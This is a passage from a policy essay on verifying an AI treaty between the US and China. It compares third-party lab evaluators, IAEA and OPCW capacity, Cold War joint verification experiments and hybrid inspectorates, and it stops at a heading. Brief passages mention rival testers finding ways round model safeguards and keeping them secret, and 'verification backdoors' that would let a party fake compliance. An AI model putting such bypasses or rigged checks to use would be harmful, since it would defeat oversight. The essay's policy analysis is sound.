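Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR had already disagreed with the company in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But the need to stay on good terms with developers influences METR's work. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's staff acknowledge leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. They also say they tried not to invite comparisons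 between companies, whereas treaty inspectors could hardly avoid comparing the parties.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz concludes that this falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told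 NPR that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a developer while having other significant business with it.

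Auditors under the White House accord are to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring "are operating as intended". This comes close to checking whether the safeguards are switched on, but the company decides how they are meant to work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

None of these arrangements is treaty verification, because developers take part voluntarily and nobody involved has the job of deciding whether a government has kept an agreement.

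### Testers from a rival or from an inspectorate

If Chinese officials tested an American model for hacking ability, they would learn how good one of America's best hacking tools was. Testing its safeguards would be even more sensitive, because testers look for ways round them. A rival that found a way round could keep it secret and use it later. The inspecting side would also risk its own secrets, since good questions about weapons can reveal what its experts know.

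Even friendly evaluators face heavy restrictions on what they can share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was studying how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research, an unusually sensitive subject, so a report on weapons tests might need fewer redactions. Still, if Chinese officials received only the conclusions, they would lose the main advantage of reciprocal verification, which is that each government can judge the evidence for itself.

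To examine the evidence on behalf of both countries, an inspectorate would need a legal right to something like METR's access at Anthropic, but at every major developer in either country. Its staff would gradually learn the weaknesses of all the leading models, which would make the inspectorate an obvious target for spies.

Access alone would not settle every dispute. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

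If an inspectorate sent its board findings this uncertain, the member governments would probably interpret them to suit themselves. The parties could leave less room for interpretation by choosing a narrow rule, such as a maximum score on a secret set of weapons questions, so that inspectors could report the model's score.

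## Technical capacity: staff, money and speed

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in struggled with the evidence from one incident at one company. Checking every large developer in two countries would take a permanent staff, a reliable budget, and a way to update methods as AI changes.

### What the two inspectorates can field

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the agency's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million pays for running nuclear verification. An undated IAEA brochure reports almost 850 safeguards staff from 95 countries. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports about 800 inspectors, but that figure probably includes analysts, technicians and managers who rarely visit a plant.

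In 2025 IAEA staff made nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). They also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2023, the latest year with an available count of inspection days, inspectors spent over 14,000 days at more than 1,300 sites, Nuclear Engineering International reported. That averages less than five days per verification, with only about 38 inspectors in the field on an average day. Dividing the 2026 budget by 3,000 gives about €57,000 per verification, although the budget also covers laboratories and analysis.

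A small staff can cover many sites because instruments do much of the monitoring. The safeguards department has about 55,600 pieces of equipment, which cost over €259 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. This may partly reflect what the treaties covered, since no government would want a rival's camera running all year inside a missile base.

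The OPCW is much smaller, with about 100 inspectors according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW (2025) approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. Its regular budget was €85.1 million in 2024, according to an earlier OPCW document. The 2026 budget covers 210 inspections of chemical plants, and 241 are planned for 2027. The Indian delegation to the OPCW (2025), in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, noted that 241 was the normal number before the pandemic.

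How many AI sites a staff of this size could inspect depends on the rule being checked. Checking a register with a team of ten for five days a year at each of 200 large data centres would take 10,000 inspector-days, no more than the IAEA already manages. But if a compute ceiling required thirty resident monitors, as at Votkinsk, at each of fifty sites, the inspectorate would need 1,500 people for that task alone.

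### Who pays, and when

Members of both bodies have held their budgets down for years. The IAEA's staff asked for an increase to match inflation in 2026 and 2027, but members agreed only to keep the cash amount the same, which cut €51 million from the proposed two-year budget.

Some members also pay late. An EU statement on the IAEA's 2025 accounts put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had charged members for that year. At the OPCW, 32 states were in arrears in November 2025. The Korea Times reports that the United States and China together account for 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget, and that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon.

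Late payment is a bigger danger for an AI inspectorate than for the IAEA. The same two countries would probably be its largest contributors and the main countries it inspected, so either could slow inspections of itself by paying late, without refusing access. The IAEA can suspend the vote of a member more than two years in arrears, but a developer could train several generations of models in that time. Requiring members to pay several years in advance would be a better safeguard.

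### The price of doing it yourself

A national agency can start faster than an international inspectorate. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, and American teams were inspecting Soviet missile sites that July. The OPCW made its first inspections in 1997, more than four years after states began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, though much of that delay was spent waiting for enough states to ratify it.

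Reciprocal inspection is expensive, however. The early estimate was that the American agency would need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year to handle one country's share of one treaty. American prices have nearly tripled since 1988, so that would be over $300 million today, well above what the IAEA spends on verification. Each side needs teams to send abroad and escorts for the other side's teams at home, and the early plans also had to cover the permanent post at Votkinsk.

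The agency drew most of its people from the armed forces, which already had missile specialists and Russian speakers. It later took on other treaties, and in 1998 the Pentagon merged it into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Because the successor works on countering weapons of mass destruction in general, its total budget is a poor guide to the cost of inspections.

### Pay

Neither the Pentagon nor the IAEA had to compete for staff with employers like today's AI companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

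The figure for inspectors looks about right. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)* advertises an inspector's job at the third professional grade. The OPCW estimated pay for a 2026 post one grade lower at $6,942 a month, or about $83,000 a year, so an inspector should earn somewhat more. International officials usually pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap a little.

The figure for engineers is harder to confirm because the highest-paid engineers get much of their pay in shares, whose value changes. Leading American developers have commonly advertised base salaries of $300,000 or more for research engineers, plus shares. A total of $500,000 is therefore believable for a senior engineer, but probably only a small group earns $3 million.

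Reciprocal inspection would face the same problem, since national governments can't match these salaries either. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000. A government can get round its own pay scale by hiring contractors or posting military officers, and Beijing could press a company to lend its staff. An international body has fewer ways to get round its pay scale. The OPCW follows the UN's scale, whose benchmark is the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one. An AI inspectorate would probably have to abandon that scale for its specialists.

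Trained inspectors could count chips and check seals without being able to design a frontier model, but assessing safety tests and training records would take highly paid engineers. If ten developers each hosted a team of ten specialists, paying each specialist $500,000 a year would cost $50 million annually, more than the OPCW's entire verification budget. At $3 million each, the total would be $300 million.

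Even that is small compared with what the industry spends. At $30,000 a chip, the 320,000 chips in the earlier example of a forbidden training run would cost $9.6 billion. The two governments could afford the specialists. I suspect it would be harder to persuade finance ministries to let an international body pay its staff more than the ministers earn.

### Seven years and out

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on service for a loss of experienced people. The OPCW describes itself in a job advertisement as a "non-career organisation with limited staff tenure". With 100 inspectors and a seven-year limit, at least fourteen, however good, have to leave in an average year.

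Replacing inspectors takes time. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a six-month introductory course for new inspectors, which eleven people completed in the year to June 2025. An inspector who took a six-month course and left after seven years would have spent about 7 per cent of the job in basic training.

A limit on how long inspectors serve makes more sense for AI than for chemistry in one respect, because an engineer who left industry seven years ago would know little about how developers train models now. But regular turnover would mean that many former inspectors knew the weaknesses of every leading model. Some would go home to work for their governments, and others would get offers from the companies they had inspected. An AI inspectorate could instead offer longer contracts with paid leave for research, and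 require a waiting period before anyone joined a developer.

### National institutes as a source of inspectors

Governments already employ some of the people an agreement would need. Britain set up what became its AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and the institute now has more than 100 technical staff. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024, although it can also draw on its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

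China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its members presented in February 2025. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, not an agency with a large staff of its own, so comparing budgets would be of little use. The US government would also find it harder to tell whether a Chinese tester worked for the state, a university or a developer.

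The British institute is the most useful example for an inspectorate. Within about three years of its founding, it was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, in a country with a small share of the world's compute. But it relies on developers' consent and good relations with Washington, and testers from an international body couldn't count on having either.

### Can an inspectorate borrow what it lacks?

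One argument for reciprocal inspection is that expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China. A neutral body without these experts would miss violations that a rival's engineers would spot. If it hired them, it would depend on the two countries it was supposed to judge.

The IAEA has dealt with a milder form of this problem with outside help. In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission supported its safeguards work through 281 tasks. They lent experts, developed instruments, and opened their plants for inspector training. The United States provided a system that measures uranium in storage cylinders without an inspector present, and Germany provided software for a hand-held radiation detector.

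Rival states contribute to the IAEA's technical work. Experts from thirteen countries, including Russia and the United States, helped it define a model of a secret nuclear facility, which its analysts use to estimate how quickly a state could produce enough material for a weapon. As well as using its own laboratories, the agency sends samples to a network of 26 qualified laboratories, including some in the United States, Russia and China. It gives the samples code numbers to hide their origin and regularly compares the laboratories' results.

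An AI inspectorate could copy parts of this. American, Chinese and neutral laboratories could each examine the same type of sensor for hidden functions, or analyse the same power readings without knowing which country's data centre produced them. If the American and Chinese laboratories agreed, neither government could easily dismiss the result.

Coding the samples to hide their origin would work less well for models, because an expert could probably recognise a leading company's model from its answers. Most countries that lend nuclear experts want the IAEA to catch somebody else, whereas American AI specialists would be helping an inspectorate examine American companies. They might hold back their best methods, and their employers would have commercial reasons to encourage that. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq is also a warning against borrowing the inspectors themselves.

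The IAEA has its own laboratory near Vienna, and its own staff draw the conclusions. An AI inspectorate would likewise need enough permanent specialists, perhaps a few dozen, to notice wrong or self-serving advice from those who lend it experts. With that core, the argument that only great powers have the expertise is weak for counting chips and reading sensors. It is much stronger for finding a new model's dangerous abilities, because the best methods may exist only inside the company that made it.

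### How fast can the rules change?

The expertise goes out of date quickly. Inspection procedures have changed much more slowly than AI capabilities, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect to change on cycles of six to 24 months. Recent releases suggest cycles closer to six months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and had a version 5.1 by September.

Two parties can act without consulting anyone else. The INF Treaty's commission agreed a detailed memorandum on inspection procedures in December 1989, almost eighteen months after inspections began. New START let its commission change the treaty's protocol without new ratification, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights, but the commission could not use this power once Russia stopped attending.

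The OPCW did not add anything to its lists of controlled chemicals until November 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. The additions, which took effect in June 2020, covered the Novichok family of nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018.

The 22-year wait makes the OPCW look slower than it was, since for most of that time no government had pressed for a change. The convention already banned the use of Novichoks during the wait, because it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. An AI agreement could copy this design, with a broad ban in the treaty and the technical details in lists that are easier to amend.

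The IAEA can take years to change how it works, even when it needs no new treaty. In 2019 its staff began to revise how they plan inspections for each state, and they finished the internal procedure in 2024. By June 2025 they had applied the new method to 45 states. The Additional Protocol, which gave the agency new legal powers, took about six years.

The table compares these delays with the pace of AI progress, again assuming that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year.

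| Change | Period | Delay | Compute needed by the end, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF inspection memorandum | July 1988 to December 1989 | 18 months | 35% |
| Novichoks added to the OPCW's lists | March 2018 to June 2020 | 27 months | 21% |
| IAEA's new planning method | 2019 to 2024 | About 5 years | 3% |
| Text of the Additional Protocol | 1991 to 1997 | About 6 years | 1.6% |

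Even the fastest of these would be too slow for a compute ceiling. By the time the parties had agreed on a revision, a developer could get the forbidden ability with about a third of the compute. Having only two parties therefore helps, but less than avoiding negotiation altogether would. The treaty could lower the ceiling every year by a fixed formula unless the parties agreed to stop it, and could let technical staff update the test questions and sensor settings themselves. Under either model, the two governments would then have to negotiate only when the formula proved wrong.

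## Joint verification research between rivals

A formula could tighten a compute ceiling without new talks, but inspectors would still need sensors and tests that both governments accepted. American and Soviet scientists faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the 1980s and tried to solve it by testing verification methods together. Joint testing might help rivals trust the methods or each other, but it might do neither.

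### Seismometers beside the test sites

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it at the time, though both said they were observing it. American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. They considered the estimates accurate to within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test would usually produce an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons.

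Some of the error came from geology. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overstates the size of explosions elsewhere. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of a 1965 American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80 kilotons, which the Nevada formula put at 300. The US Air Force corrected its estimates of Soviet tests for this, but by only about half as much as the data suggested. During the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

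The Soviet Union paused its nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration declined. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the stations were meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. By July, American and Soviet seismologists were running the first station together near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The permanent instruments, in boreholes 300 feet deep, were to be sensitive enough to detect an explosion of a few tons at the test site.

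In 1987 the team set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons beside the site to demonstrate the stations' sensitivity, while three US congressmen and several reporters watched. Cochran, the NRDC scientist who conceived the project, recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that the Soviet hosts then took the visitors to see the Krasnoyarsk radar, two years before Moscow admitted that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The project held a similar demonstration in Nevada in April 1988.

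Both governments limited what the scientists could do. In July 1986 Moscow had not decided whether to let the Americans record Soviet nuclear tests once the pause ended, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Moscow resumed testing in February 1987, and in June the partners agreed to move the stations. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method that Washington preferred.

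The stations did improve the technical case for seismic monitoring. An instrument inside the country can record several kinds of wave whose errors are largely independent. If each kind gives an estimate accurate to within a factor K, combining Z of them gives an accuracy of

F = K^(1/√Z)

With K = 2, using two kinds of wave reduces the factor to 1.6, and using three reduces it to 1.5. Knowing the true size of some past explosions also helps. A Soviet journal published a list of sizes in 1989, and for four explosions that a Norwegian station had recorded, the published sizes matched the station's measurements to within a factor of 1.3.

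### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements. For CORRTEX, engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments measured how fast the cable shortened, which indicated the size of the explosion. The US administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

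In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They settled on an experiment in which each side would measure an explosion at the other's site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that the two governments agreed to use explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, to allow both measurement methods, and to write whichever proved accurate into the treaty.

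The first explosion took place in Nevada in August 1988. CORRTEX measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The highest and lowest figures differ by only 16 per cent, well within the error of either method, so neither side had reason to accuse the other. But the results didn't settle which method was better, and TASS mocked CORRTEX for registering an American "violation". After the second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should enable the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

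The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of the joint experiments for this. Van der Vink and Paine think the long delay had more to do with disputes inside the US government over whether to limit testing at all. Both worked for organisations that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had an interest in defending the seismic method. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had also concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurements. The experiments probably helped by giving reluctant officials a procedure they could accept, even if seismic monitoring was already good enough.

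### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

The NRDC and the Soviet Academy next tried to detect a nuclear warhead at sea. The Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, but the United States replied that nobody could verify such a limit. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta, with one nuclear-armed missile in its launch tubes, for seven experiments with different radiation detectors.

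The American team placed a germanium detector, which measures the energy of gamma rays very precisely, on the launch tube about 70 centimetres from the warhead. The hosts allowed ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer enforced the limit, but the Americans stretched this to about 24 by adding set-up and calibration periods. They found uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, estimated that the detector would probably have worked at up to four metres. Neutron detectors on a Soviet helicopter detected the warhead from as far as 76 metres away, but two of the other Soviet instruments failed to detect it. The scientists agreed that shielding could defeat all these methods.

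The scientists disagreed about how much the measurements revealed about the warhead. Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, wrote that the measurements revealed no sensitive design information, although they did show that all the uranium was highly enriched and had almost no heavy metal around it. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed their conclusion. Cochran reports that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, compared the readings with a library of American designs to find which type of warhead fitted them best. He thinks the result did not harm Soviet security, but adds that China may have done the same analysis.

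Months later, Cochran visited the Soviet institute that had supplied the helicopter equipment and learned that the Soviet Union had been using it to spy on American warships. His hosts showed him close-up photographs of American sailors. The joint experiment had shown that the equipment worked, which was as relevant to concerns about espionage as it was to verification.

No treaty on naval weapons followed. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Cochran that nobody had found an effective way to verify one. Less than two years later, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, without verification.

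### Britain, Norway and the two requirements

The *Slava* experiment recorded a full spectrum, so other laboratories could analyse it for design secrets. In 2007 Britain and Norway began work on an information barrier, a device that would avoid this. It compares the reading from a radiation detector with an agreed standard and displays only a pass or a fail. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a portable version, made from ordinary commercial electronics, that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold. In 2012 the partners tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay, in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present, and then modified it to make it more accurate. They have not reported a test on a warhead.

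The host must be sure that a device like this leaks nothing about the weapon, and the inspecting side must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show a pass. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the less information the device gives out, the harder it is for an inspector to notice a false result. The inspecting side would like to see the raw readings or take the device home afterwards to examine it, but the host can't release anything that might have stored the warhead's data. Hoibraten (2011), describing the Norwegian side of the work, warned that a barrier is useful only to the extent that the parties trust it.

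An exercise in 2010 showed that inspectors had to trust much more than the device. British staff played the hosts at a real nuclear weapons site, and Norwegians played the inspectors. For security reasons, the hosts would not supply building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made. The Norwegians could not rule out that material might leave by another route or that the hosts might "spoof" the measurement. Although they had helped develop the device, they did not trust its readings in a building they hardly knew, and they failed to work out a suitable inspection plan.

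Persbo and Bjorningstad (2008) expected contact between inspectors and hosts to produce trust and cooperation. Exercises between friendly governments give that idea only mixed support. When the United States and Britain practised monitoring the dismantlement of a warhead in 2010 and 2011, they soon ran into confusion and friction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the monitoring side had not expected to have to justify some of the checks it wanted to carry out. Britain and Norway concluded that a cooperative host helps, but that only clear procedures agreed in advance protect against a change in either side's behaviour.

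### Which AI research could rivals share?

Devices for monitoring data centres would have to meet the same two requirements, so American and Chinese engineers would have good reason to develop them together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assess four areas of research for four risks of cooperating with a rival: that the work will advance dangerous AI abilities generally, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

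| Area | Main risks | Safer parts |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Hidden flaws in the method; exposure of chip designs and site security | Confirming claims whose content both sides already know |
| Shared protocols | A country steering the rules to its own advantage | Writing down existing knowledge, such as a common definition of an AI incident |
| Shared infrastructure | Misuse of computers; tampering with software | General software for running tests |
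| Evaluations | Techniques that draw out dangerous abilities; secrets about weapons or cyber defences | Tests for false or biased content; making tests more reliable |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. They include verification mainly because it usually confirms a claim and does not discover anything new about a system. For example, a better way to prove how much compute a training run used would probably not help anyone build a stronger model.

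However, the favourable rating covers a broad category that includes labelling AI-generated images and proving properties of software. The methods a compute ceiling needs most are among the riskiest, because engineers who design monitoring hardware may need detailed knowledge of the chips. A rival could also build in what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that would later let it fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This should work better for software, which anyone can read, than for a chip, which experts have to take apart.

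Rivals could reduce the risk by starting with chips that both countries already own and models whose weights are public. In an AI version of the 1988 experiment, each country might run a training job of undisclosed size while the other estimated the compute from agreed sensors. The host would then reveal the true figure so the other side could check its estimate, as seismologists did with the published Soviet yields. Results from older chips might not carry over to the newest ones, but both sides would at least learn how large the errors were before either based an accusation on such an estimate.

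### American and Chinese contacts so far

Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have worked with Chinese colleagues more often than with those from any other foreign country, although they do most of their safety research without foreign co-authors. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese scientists have issued joint statements calling for international cooperation, and a meeting in Venice identified verification as a possible subject for joint research. In July 2026, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter also called for work on tools.

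China's Tsinghua University and America's Brookings Institution have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The participants have produced three reports on terminology. This work is modest but useful, since the host's ambiguous description of its own building helped confuse the Norwegian inspectors. Xiao proposes joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing. Sun expects mutual transparency on military subjects to be difficult in the near term, so he would begin with less sensitive ones.

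In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues surveyed cooperation on AI between the United States and China. They described co-written papers, company laboratories and government talks, but no joint test of a verification method. Their survey can't rule out a later or secret test.

Access to advanced models would be an obstacle. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and that no Chinese institution was among the roughly 150 organisations that received help defending their systems. But they think securing models with published weights is an unsolved problem that would benefit from collaboration. Nearly all Chinese models have published weights, so researchers from both countries could study them without either government having to release anything.

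### Leaks, delay and the political thaw

Critics can point to the *Slava* as proof that joint experiments leak know-how. A weapons laboratory learned more about the warhead than the scientists who measured it thought possible, and AI researchers could likewise underestimate how much others could learn from a power reading or a network log. The British and Norwegian work suggests a partial answer. The partners excluded all information that could help anyone build a weapon, and tested the device on plutonium samples instead of warheads. For AI, a government could also have its own experts try to extract secrets from trial data before sharing it.

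Research can also become a substitute for restraint. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside an announced explosion, so it can't detect a secret test or help police a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because the more time the two countries spent on an irrelevant method, the easier it would be to resist demands for a ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the strategy worked, but they also think the experiments set a precedent for intrusive checks, which a worldwide monitoring system could build on.

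Governments that didn't want to limit AI could use joint research in the same way, announcing one study after another while their developers kept developing it. The 1988 agreement at least specified what would happen if the methods worked. Two governments running an AI research programme could go further by setting in advance the accuracy a method must reach and their deadline for deciding whether to use it.

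The hardest objection to answer is that the experiments succeeded because Gorbachev wanted to end the Cold War. He ordered the navy to provide the *Slava* warhead even though Yuli Khariton, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory, strenuously objected. An earlier attempt at cooperation had failed when relations worsened. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet Union agreed a few months later, but by then Washington had decided that the technology controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan prevented it from supplying the equipment.

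Amramina and Pilipenko, in a Russian history of the seismic project, argue that private organisations can influence the political climate and achieve what politicians cannot. The timing partly supports this, since the NRDC signed its agreement more than four months before Moscow accepted intrusive inspection in principle at Reykjavik. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC credits its project with helping to persuade key members, though Congress later dropped the measure. But the Soviet Union had already gone nine months without testing when the scientists signed. The project probably helped improve relations between the two countries, but the scientists could not have worked in Kazakhstan if relations had not already been improving.

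Joint research on AI verification seems unlikely to make Washington and Beijing trust each other, but it could give them a method whose errors they both understand. They would then have it ready if relations improve or a crisis forces them to act. Preparation matters more for AI than it did for nuclear testing because specialists expect some of the necessary tools to take years to develop.

### Rival teams or an inspectorate's tools?

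The 1988 experiment suited reciprocal verification because national teams measured each other's explosions and each government drew its own conclusions. The United States also refused to publish the yield of the Soviet explosion, even though Moscow had agreed to its release, so independent seismologists could not use it to improve their own estimates. If American and Chinese laboratories developed a sensor on the same terms, both governments might trust it, but everyone else would have to take their word for it.

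The seismic stations led to a more open project. In 1988, an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey took up the idea with the Soviet Academy and planned about 20 stations in the Soviet Union, with a similar number in the United States sending data to the Soviets. Britain and Norway designed their work partly to find a role for countries without nuclear weapons, and they discussed it with 12 such countries at a workshop in 2011. Euratom, an existing inspectorate, was present at Dounreay and saw the device in use.

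Whether joint research prepares an inspectorate depends mostly on who takes part and what they publish. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cooperation should extend as deep as possible into a verification system's components and procedures, because all of them will probably need to be open to checking for an agreement to be trusted. This reasoning also supports including neutral countries. A laboratory in Singapore or Switzerland that helped to design a sensor could later train an inspectorate's staff to check it for tampering. If the laboratory joined only after the United States and China had fixed the design, it would first have to take the sensor apart to learn how it works.

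## Arrangements that combine the two models

Governments have already combined reciprocal inspection with an inspectorate. Under the Iran deal, the parties set the limits and judged compliance while the IAEA monitored. Brazil and Argentina, the members of the European Union, and the United States and Russia each divided the work differently.

### Brazil and Argentina

In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina both had unsafeguarded enrichment programmes, and neither had joined the NPT. Their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, which led to informal meetings between technical experts. In 1985 their elected successors committed both countries to purely peaceful use, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. Reciprocal inspections began in November 1990, when the two governments also opened talks with the IAEA, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering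 International.

In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. ABACC has a small permanent staff and borrows most of its inspectors from the two governments. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, but during an inspection they answer to ABACC, not to their own governments. A commission with two members from each country supervises the agency. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other can suspend or end it.

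Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement in December 1991 that put all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. It took effect in March 1994. Dias (2024) explains that the governments wanted to show the rest of the world that their programmes were peaceful, which they could not do by reassuring each other. The IAEA draws its own conclusions and, according to NTI, would refer a breach to the Security Council.

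Each plant therefore deals with its national nuclear commission, ABACC and the IAEA. A speaker in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* called this complicated "because there are so many interfaces", but said it worked. Marzo (2025) reports that by 2025 ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced and most of them with the IAEA.

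The system has not removed the conflict between openness and secrecy. In 2004 Brazil kept its centrifuges at Resende behind screens, and the IAEA eventually accepted a partial view. Brazil and Argentina also shared an interest in limiting outside access. Neither had accepted the Additional Protocol by 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, agreed to treat the four-party agreement as an alternative to it. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep an inspectorate weak.

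ABACC is the closest precedent for rivals who want both their own inspectors and an outside body. But Brazil and Argentina had no nuclear weapons to give up, and they had spent a decade improving relations before they created ABACC.

### Euratom

Inspectors from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), founded in 1958, work for the European Commission and deal directly with the companies that hold civilian nuclear material, whereas ABACC works through national commissions. During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspections meant Western Europe would be inspecting itself. Under a compromise signed in 1973, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA gained the right to verify their findings and reach its own conclusions.

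The two inspectorates duplicated a lot of work until 1992, when they agreed to share equipment and to send one inspector wherever one was enough. A global AI inspectorate could work with a regional one in the same way, which would help small countries that want to pool their experts.

France is a nuclear-weapon state, but Euratom inspections of its civilian material are compulsory. This is better evidence that a nuclear power will accept binding inspection than the voluntary offers to the IAEA are, although France can still exclude material it needs for defence.

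Euratom can also penalise a company directly. In 1990 the European Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months for breaking Euratom's rules. A similar power over AI developers would let an inspectorate act against a careless company without accusing its government. But Euratom depends on European law and courts, and the United States and China share no comparable legal system.

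### The Trilateral Initiative

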